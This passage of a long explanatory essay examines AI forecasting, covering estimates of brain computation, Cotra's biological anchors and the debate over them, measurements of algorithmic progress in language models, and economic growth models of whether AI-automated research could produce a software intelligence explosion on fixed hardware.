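If the middle estimates hold, running a brain-sized computation has been affordable for years. In 2020, ten V100 GPUs, with a combined peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, cost about $100,000. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, exceeding even the 10¹⁷ figure. Nobody had a program that could use either machine to do a person's work, as we would expect if software were the bottleneck.

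Memory requirements raise the cost of running a single artificial brain. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses takes 100 terabytes, and an H800 holds 80 gigabytes, so one brain would need 1,250 chips, at a cost of $2,500 an hour. But those chips could do the calculations for about 300 brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. If 300 copies shared the same stored weights, the cost per copy would fall back to about $8 an hour. Copies that each kept learning different things would cost more, because they could not share all their weights.

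If a brain instead performs 10²¹ FLOP/s, running one would take 40 large data centres, and hardware would be an obvious obstacle even for someone who already had the right program. Carlsmith considered a figure this high unlikely, but his evidence doesn't rule it out.

### A trained brain and an untrained one

All these figures are for running a trained system, and training takes far more. Carlsmith gave the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP per picture but took 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

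This matters for the software bottleneck because, as he pointed out, training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. A lab with cheap enough computing might therefore use training to make up for some of what it doesn't know. To judge whether hardware is scarce, a forecaster has to count the computation needed to produce the software as well as to run it.

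One possible answer is the amount of computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. On H800s running at 25% of peak, this would cost a little over $2 million.

Developers passed this mark long ago. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, so training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 36 such lifetimes. Either brains compute much more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or they get more out of each FLOP than current training methods do. The second explanation would suggest that better learning algorithms exist, since brains already use one, though brains owe some of their efficiency to evolution, which produced that algorithm.

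### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, turned such comparisons into a forecast of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with her, describes her draft report as an attempt to build a probabilistic model. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra's framework treats compute as a key bottleneck, so it cannot be independent evidence that compute is the bottleneck.

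Cotra estimated how much training compute would be enough, using several biological reference points, or anchors, and then forecast when someone could afford each amount. One anchor is a human lifetime of learning. Another is all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution, which she put at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. A computer running at 10²⁵ FLOP/s would take more than 300 million years to do that much. A third uses the amount of information in the genome.

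The most heavily weighted anchors assumed a neural network that takes about as much computation to run as a brain performs. The computation needed to train it depends on how long the network must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Suppose it uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience and needs 10¹⁵ examples. Training then takes 10³¹ FLOP if each example lasts a second, 3,600 times as much if each lasts an hour, and about 30 million times as much if each lasts a year.

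The next table converts these amounts into dates. It starts from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The first column of dates assumes effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, which is roughly what Cotra expected for these years, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* The second assumes 10.7-fold growth a year, a figure the retrospective takes from Epoch AI's data.

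| Anchor | Training compute with 2020 algorithms, FLOP | Date at 3.6-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ | 2021 | 2020 |
| Brain-sized network, one-second examples | 10³¹ | 2033 | 2027 |
| Brain-sized network, one-hour examples | 4 × 10³⁴ | 2040 | 2031 |
| Brain-sized network, one-year examples | 3 × 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2051 | 2037 |

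These are simple extrapolations. Cotra's own dates for the larger amounts were later because she expected growth to slow. She also raised the lifetime figure to allow for machines learning less efficiently than children, and left a 10% chance that all the anchors were much too low. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports her overall forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. By 2022 she had moved her median from 2052 to 2040.

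Cotra's largest error was about algorithms. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the retrospective puts the actual gain at 200%, a tripling. She had warned that she had researched this part of the model least. Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research, moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model and got 2030.

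On the same figures, physical training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, so the largest training runs of 2026 would use about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or nearly 700 lifetimes of brain computation. Because algorithms have improved, matching these runs at 2020 efficiency would take about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The brain-sized network in the table that needs the least compute would take 20 times that much, and the one with hour-long examples tens of thousands of times as much. So the absence of AGI so far is evidence against the plain lifetime anchor, at least for current algorithms, but not against the larger anchors.

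### Does biology fix the number?

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use power differently, and he thought they also use computation differently. In his view, the amount of computation AGI needs depends on the algorithm, and nobody can calculate it from facts about biology until the algorithm is known.

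He also pointed out that Cotra's proposal required something like ten trillion times as much computation as the single brain on which earlier forecasters had based their estimates. He expected researchers to find a method that needed less computation before anyone had enough to use the more demanding one, so even a correct calculation for today's methods would give too late a date.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were meant to bound the answer, not pinpoint it. He argued that if training a brain-sized network by known methods would work, AGI should arrive not much later than the date when someone can afford the training. A cheaper method would only make it arrive sooner.

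This is a reasonable defence, but the bound depends on the assumption that the computation-heavy method works. That assumption is doubtful for evolution. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that the 10⁴¹ figure covers the animals' nervous systems but leaves out the world they lived in. A program that repeated evolution would also have to simulate bodies, predators and weather, which could take far more computation than storing text or running an Atari game. The lifetime anchor isn't a firm lower bound either, because someone might find an algorithm that learns more efficiently than people do.

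Astral Codex Ten concludes that the new paradigm Yudkowsky predicted had not appeared by 2026, and that progress had stayed fairly smooth and measurable. But Yudkowsky was right that the 2050s looked too late. The retrospective also found that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. The odder anchors therefore matter less than critics supposed, but this doesn't show that the remaining one is correct. Only the growth rates have really been tested, because nobody has yet built the system for which the anchors are supposed to predict how much computation is needed.

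### One gaming card

Byrnes expects that AGI built on a brain-like learning algorithm could think at human speed on something like a single consumer gaming card, and that even training it from scratch would not require a data centre. A good gaming card peaks at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate.

One of his reasons is that a programmer who understood the cortex's algorithm could leave out the biological machinery, much as a program that does a V100's arithmetic doesn't have to simulate its transistors. The other is that people learn nearly everything they know within a lifetime. Twenty years of waking experience is about 420 million seconds. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, learning from it would take 4 × 10²² FLOP, about an eighth of the compute used to train GPT-3. One card running continuously at its peak rate would need 13 years, and 160 cards could in principle finish in a month.

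Memory is a serious objection. A card with 24 gigabytes can store only one byte for about every 4,000 synapses, even at the lower count of 10¹⁴. Byrnes can therefore be right only if most of what synapses store is redundant or irrelevant to intelligence. That is possible, since brains use many unreliable parts, but nobody has shown how much of the stored information they could do without.

The comparison with a chip may also be too generous. Brains evolved under strong pressure to save energy, and Christiano expected that for at least some tasks, the brain uses most of its resources and its methods are nearly as efficient as possible. If those tasks include the reasoning and learning that AGI needs, clever programming could not reduce the computation by much.

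Byrnes's estimate also applies only to an algorithm that nobody has found. A different algorithm can need hundreds of lifetimes' worth of computation, as today's language models do. Finding the one Byrnes has in mind might take a few good ideas tested on small machines or thousands of large experiments, and we can't tell which from how little computation the finished program would need.

If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, many organisations have enough hardware to run an AGI as efficient as a brain, though perhaps not enough to develop one. Cotra and Byrnes could both accept that figure and still disagree about the bottleneck. Cotra's model assumes that a large enough training run can produce the missing software, which makes compute the scarce input. Byrnes thinks the software depends on an insight that more chips won't supply. Choosing between their views requires knowing how researchers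 find better algorithms and how much computing power the search uses.

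## How much of past progress came from better software

In one older field of computing, two decades of better software helped about as much as two decades of better hardware. Programs in this field try to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. In 2020 Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran programs from 2019 on computers from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, as *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) recounts.

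Katja Grace had found something similar in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which covered logical problems of this kind, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. Better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. The pace varies a lot between fields, though. In 2021 Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson examined more than 100 families of algorithms and found that many had barely improved, while 30 to 43% had outpaced hardware on problems of moderate size.

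### Compute for a fixed score

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured algorithmic efficiency in image recognition by rebuilding published designs. They found that by 2019, training a network to match the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest took 44 times less compute, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year.

Language models are harder to compare because their developers rarely aim for the same score. Ho and colleagues therefore collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law to their errors in predicting standard collections of text:

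error = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The formula treats better software as if it gave each model more parameters and data, by factors that grow at yearly rates a and b. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so efficiency grows at the combined rate a + b. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months. This is a 2.7-fold gain a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. People usually round the gain to threefold.

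Part of the uncertainty arises because developers adopted better methods and bought more chips at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The formula also assumes that every lab has equally good software on any given date. Parker Whitfill pointed out in 2025 that this is false and could bias the result in either direction. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, accepted that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of his estimate.

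### Dividing the credit

Logarithms turn the multiplication in effective compute into addition, so they can divide the credit between hardware and software. If efficiency grows s-fold a year and training compute grows h-fold, then

software's share = ln s / (ln s + ln h)

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. With 4.5-fold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, and software accounts for 42% of that growth. Without software progress, each year's growth in effective compute would have taken about 21 months.

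Software's share depends heavily on the figure used for efficiency growth. If efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, the share falls to 21%, and at 2.5-fold it is 38%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold for efficiency, with compute growing fivefold, which puts software's share between 30% and 53%.

Higher spending has contributed more than cheaper computation to the growth in effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the compute a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold a year, spending 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. On those figures, software supplies 45% of the growth in effective compute, spending 38% and cheaper computation only 17%. Companies got most of their extra compute by buying more chips, which they could afford only because models had become useful enough to attract the money.

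Ho and colleagues also estimated how much algorithms contributed to the improvement in performance, which is different from algorithms' share of effective compute. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could arrive. Algorithms accounted for 5 to 40% of the improvement in predicting text, depending on which models they compared. The figure was only about 7% between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, because compute had grown so much.

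### Two changes that matter more at scale

Ho's method measures how much efficiency improved but not which inventions improved it. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT investigated this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small modern transformers with and without older versions of particular parts, such as those that represent word order or keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Most of the newer parts saved less than half the compute, and some made almost no difference.

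They also compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, whereas a transformer can access every earlier token directly. Together, all the tested changes, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the gains partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold, far below Ho's extrapolation of 22,000-fold for roughly the same period.

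A proposed explanation is that some inventions save more computation as models get larger. Sorting shows how this can happen. A simple method takes about n² steps to sort n items, and a better one takes about n × log₂ n. The better method is about 100 times as fast for 1,000 items and about 50,000 times as fast for a million, even though the method itself is the same.

Gundlach and colleagues found a difference of this kind between the LSTM and the transformer. The part of the error that training can remove fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the transformer, where C is compute. Halving that error would therefore take about 31,000 times the compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times with a transformer. A transformer without its post-2017 parts improved at nearly the same rate as a modern one, so those later inventions gave roughly the same saving at every size.

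The other change that matters more at scale is a better balance between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of their extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, this meant using 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. DeepMind's 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. The imbalance from following the 2020 advice grows with compute, so correcting it saves more in larger models.

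Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets gives a 352-fold gain from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold from everything else. Together, these multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total gain in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total may be smaller than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over a decade.

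The experiments were tiny. The final runs took three days on eight V100 chips, and the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. Extending the curves to 2023 compute budgets means extrapolating several orders of magnitude beyond anything the team trained. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction would put the total at 485-fold or about 36,000-fold. The team also assumed that developers followed Kaplan's advice until Chinchilla, but nobody knows whether that is true for most models. The exact total is therefore weakly supported. The finding that transformers improve more steeply is better supported, because other researchers had already found it in speech recognition.

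*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) looked for a similar change in more recent models by testing whether extra compute had begun to raise scores more since late 2022. The estimates suggested that it had, but they were not statistically significant. This doesn't contradict Gundlach's result, because developers had already switched to transformers by late 2022.

### Software that needs bigger computers

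If a new method saves more on a larger computer, progress can't be divided into separate hardware and software shares. Suppose the method gives a tenfold gain at today's scale and a 300-fold gain once compute has grown a millionfold. Two labs that adopt the method and buy the extra chips end up with the same model on the same machines, whichever step they take first. But the lab that adopts the method first could credit software with the tenfold gain, or 12% of the logarithmic total, while the lab that buys the chips first would credit it with the 300-fold gain, or 29%.

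Measured progress can also continue when nobody invents anything. Gundlach's team imagined a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which run only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency appears to rise 63% a year as compute grows when the baseline is an LSTM, but it doesn't rise at all when the baseline is an ordinary transformer, because their advantage stays at twofold. This fits Sutton's bitter lesson, since the methods that gained most were those that made the best use of growing computation.

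Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A stands for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A alone changes nothing, doubling T alone gives 20,000, and doubling both gives 40,000. If real systems worked this way, a better algorithm would be useless until someone built a computer large enough for it. Real systems don't depend on compute this strictly, but the 42% figure rests on the opposite extreme, in which better software helps equally at every scale.

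They also suggest that the past may be a limited guide. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large computers because they expected larger ones every year. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have had more reason to look for other kinds of improvement. However, Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and test.

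### From threefold to tenfold a year

Ho's 2024 figure covers only pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now do much more in post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason at length. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the first reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. On science and mathematics tests, they improved results about as much as using roughly ten times the training compute would have.

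Measuring the whole process requires a scale that covers many abilities, because models soon reach the top of any single test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, then adjusted both until they predicted the scores as well as possible. Models that took different tests could then be compared through others that took both. The team described each model's capability as

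capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b reflects the quality of the software. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

This estimate is sensitive to k because k appears in the exponent. The gain is fourfold with k from Llama 2 alone and twentyfold with k from Llama 3.1. When the team estimated k from all the models together, the gain fell to between 2.7- and 3.5-fold. This range is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so the method counts some of the benefit of better software as a benefit of more compute.

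Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was that software efficiency across all of training rose tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. He found this figure hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3's software about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but their designs do not look different enough to account for that.

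Better data may explain part of the gap. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge objects to calling all progress not explained by compute "algorithmic". Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) by training seven model recipes on seven public datasets released between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave a gain of about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, much less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two.

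Cleaner data still count as better software, but gains from them may run out, since most of the datasets were selected from the same collection of web pages. Patel and Han also warn that small models benefit more from careful selection because they have less room for useless text. They suspect that newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, which a test on small models can't measure.

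Some of the highest estimates of software progress come from distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. A company that is catching up does save that compute, but the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least training compute and finds gains of 16- to 60-fold a year.

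*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) cites another estimate, based on the cost of running open models that reach a fixed score on difficult science questions. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, it found that efficiency improved 3.2-fold a year. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

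The table gives software's share of the growth in effective compute for each estimate, assuming that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold | 23% |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 33% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 42% |
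| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Cost of running open models | 3.2-fold | 44% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 54% |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all of training | 10-fold | 60% |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 65–73% |

The threefold figure for pretraining is better supported, because separate studies of text prediction and of prices both found it. The tenfold figure for all of training in recent years is plausible but depends much more on judgement. Companies have published little about the compute they use for post-training, and they can train models specifically to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

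### Abilities that older methods may never reach

All these measurements require a level of performance that both the old and new methods can reach. If the old method stops improving below that level, no amount of compute is enough and the efficiency gain has no finite value. Researchers comparing programs for planning problems have met a milder version of this difficulty. On 62% of the problems in one recent benchmark, older programs needed more than 24 hours, while modern ones took 104 seconds on average. The speed-up is at least 800-fold, but the true figure is unknown for problems that the old programs never finished.

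The same limit applies to language models. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2's error in predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But that figure doesn't cover tasks GPT-2 could not do, such as writing software and proving theorems, which people now use models for. No one has measured how much compute an LSTM would need to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, and perhaps no amount would suffice. Efficiency figures can therefore understate software progress by the largest amount in the areas that matter most for AGI.

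Estimates based only on training compute also miss improvements that do not reduce the FLOP needed for training. FlashAttention, for example, speeds up a transformer's calculations by moving less data in and out of memory, and other techniques let thousands of chips train one model without the process breaking down. These estimates overstate the savings from reasoning models, which reach a given score with less training but use more compute for each answer.

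If AGI requires a missing idea, a steady threefold gain each year may not bring it closer, because the gain may only reduce the compute needed for existing abilities. The idea might also be hard to recognize at first. Gundlach's team points out that a method could do worse than its rivals in small experiments and still outperform them at a scale that nobody has tried.

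## Whether software can keep improving on fixed hardware

The software gains measured so far came while companies were also buying more chips and hiring more researchers every year. If the chip supply stopped growing just as AI systems became able to do all the research, more efficient software would let the same chips run more automated researchers, who could then improve the software further. This loop could speed up or die out, depending on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

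Writing for Forethought in March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrated both outcomes with a hypothetical AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same computer can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if those two doublings take only three papers and then four and a half, the researchers need six weeks and then about five. Progress holds steady when each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last.

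### The growth model

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe research in general:

rate of improvement of A = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers achieve only twice as much in a year. The exponent β (beta) reflects how fast ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

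growth rate of A = c × L^λ / A^β

If β is 1, doubling efficiency halves the growth rate a given team can achieve. If λ is also 1, the company would have to double the team to keep efficiency growing at the old rate.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If doubling efficiency doubles the amount of AI labour, L grows in proportion to A and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means that

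r = λ / β

is above 1. This ratio, the returns to research effort, is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, provided both grow steadily. In the paper-writing example, r is about 0.6 in the first version and 1.7 in the second.

The assumption that L grows in proportion to A is most straightforward when software improves by needing less compute to run. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that it is more questionable when the improvement makes models more capable. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one more capable researcher is equivalent to.

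*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses r differently, for 1 + λ − β, the exponent of A in the first equation when L is proportional to A. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point but can differ elsewhere. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, r is 2 by the definition used here and 1.5 by Ord's.

Two cases show how strongly growth depends on β. In both, λ is 1 and efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research. If β is 2/3, r is 1.5 and the growth rate rises in proportion to the cube root of A, so it is ten times higher once A has grown 1,000-fold, after about 2.5 years. If β is 1.25, r is 0.8 and the growth rate falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of A, so it has halved by the time A has grown 16-fold, after about 3.6 years. The table gives growth rates as multiples of the starting rate.

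| Years | Efficiency if r = 1.5 | Growth rate if r = 1.5 | Efficiency if r = 0.8 | Growth rate if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 52 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 0.65 |
| 2.5 | 1,660 | 12 | 8.1 | 0.59 |

With r = 1.5, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 2.7 years. Like Solomonoff's equations, it would have to break down before then.

Both cases also leave out a likely jump at the start, when a company could run far more AI researchers than it has human employees. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. If a day's research takes 500,000 tokens, that would equal 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, assuming expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's.

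In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden guess that full automation would immediately make software progress about eight times as fast, with a range from two to 32. If they are right, everything in the table would happen in an eighth of the time. The accelerating case would reach its tenfold higher growth rate in under four months. Even with r = 0.8, efficiency would improve about 100-fold in the first year, so progress that is slowing down could still be dangerously fast for a while.

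### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r before any such loop exists by comparing how fast efficiency and human research effort have grown. If effort doubles every 12 months and efficiency doubles every 8 months, r is 1.5.

Eth and Davidson took their main figure from Epoch AI, which estimated r at 1.4 for computer vision, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical conditions. Efficiency figures miss many gains from post-training and new capabilities, so Eth and Davidson raised their guess for AI software to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware, because growing compute may have helped researchers find past improvements.

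Davidson and Houlden made such adjustments one at a time.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count the greater capability that efficient training allows | 2.8 |
| Add gains from post-training | 4 |
| Hold experimental compute fixed | 3 |
| Remove easy gains that come from using larger computers | 1.7 |
| Allow for easy ideas running out by 2030 | 1.2 |

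The final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, and the table shows how much of this result depends on judgement. Without the two upward adjustments, the downward ones would reduce r from 1.4 to about 0.4, the bottom of the range, and the loop would slow down from the start.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the data behind this debate are less reliable than most people realise. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's own central estimates for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and the first two include values at which progress would slow.

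Chan and colleagues averaged the three subfields and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Starting from an efficiency doubling time of four and a half months, they calculated that progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

But a λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas duplicated work would make it less than double. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but for a given r, the time needed for a tenfold acceleration is inversely proportional to λ. It would be about two years with λ = 1 and more than three with the 0.6 that Davidson and Houlden assume.

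Other weaknesses affect r itself. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in a subfield, which can miss relevant work in neighbouring subfields. Economists have mostly tested the growth equation on fields that improve by a few per cent a year, and it may not hold at the speeds in question. Chan and colleagues point out that a few brilliant researchers may achieve what any number of mediocre ones can't, in which case more capable models would add more than the equation implies.

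These analyses are not independent, because Eth and Davidson are among Chan's co-authors and all of the estimates draw on work by Epoch AI researchers. They make an r above 1 plausible, perhaps slightly more likely than not.

### How strong the loop is before full automation

Values of r show what would happen once AI did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimated whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain acceleration without more chips or people. They multiplied three quantities:

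returns to research × research gain per capability point × capability points per unit of efficiency

The loop sustains acceleration if the product is above 1. Capability here means a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In past data, the score rose by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that a gain in efficiency raises the score as much as an equal gain in compute. They put the returns to research at 1, because efficiency and total research effort had both grown about threefold a year. The research gain per point therefore has to exceed

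1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.15

or 15%. In other words, raising the score by one point takes a gain in efficiency of about 15%. If that extra point makes research at least 15% more productive, research effort keeps up with the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

They estimated the actual gain from a 2026 survey in which Anthropic engineers said the company's Claude models made them about four times as productive. They considered this figure very likely too high. The company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% a point. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain in productivity over the same 16 points.

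The shortfall is less certain than it looks, because the threshold depends on the returns to research. Epoch AI's best guess is that the efficiency of all of training grows tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still grows threefold, the returns are 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a true fourfold gain would be enough. A twofold gain, or about 4% a point, would fall short of either threshold. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think that recent points have been worth more than earlier ones.

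A loop that passes the threshold may later fall back below it. AI will probably help most with tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that part's compute to zero, training would be only twice as efficient. The rapid improvement would then end unless AI also became useful for the other part.

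One experiment suggests that agents use up the easy improvements quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had agents speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first speedups cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors could still make further gains, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. The result comes from a single task that people had already optimised heavily, and newer agents may get further before levelling off.

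### Labour without more experiments

Automated researchers would also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments and other work outside final training runs used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so adding millions more researchers without adding chips may achieve little.

How little depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments. Economists often describe this with a formula such as

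research output = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where C is experimental compute, L is labour and both start at 1. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. If ρ is negative, each is nearly useless without enough of the other. Take ρ = −0.4 and keep C at 1. As L grows, L^(−0.4) shrinks towards zero, so output approaches

(½)^(−2.5) = 5.7

and can never exceed it. The table compares this case with two others.

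| Labour multiplied by | Output if ρ = −0.4 | Output if ρ = 0 | Output if ρ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 32 | 330 |
| No limit | 5.7 | No limit | No limit |

The cap on the speed-up is very sensitive to ρ. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculates that ρ = −0.2 would cap it at about 30 times, even with unlimited labour. He also quotes Epoch AI's warning that nobody has a good estimate of how strongly researchers and experiments depend on each other.

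When ρ is 0, each tenfold increase in labour multiplies output by only about three, but there is no cap. This halves labour's effective λ and r. If labour and compute were equally important and grew equally fast in the past, an r measured from the growth of labour would be twice the r for labour alone. Halving Ho and Whitfill's 1.2 to 1.9 gives 0.6 to 0.95, which is entirely below the threshold.

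Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how much AI research depended on compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that a company trying to keep its costs down will buy more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage increase in compute per employee for each 1% rise in that relative price. If it is above 1, labour and compute can replace each other fairly well, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either holds research back.

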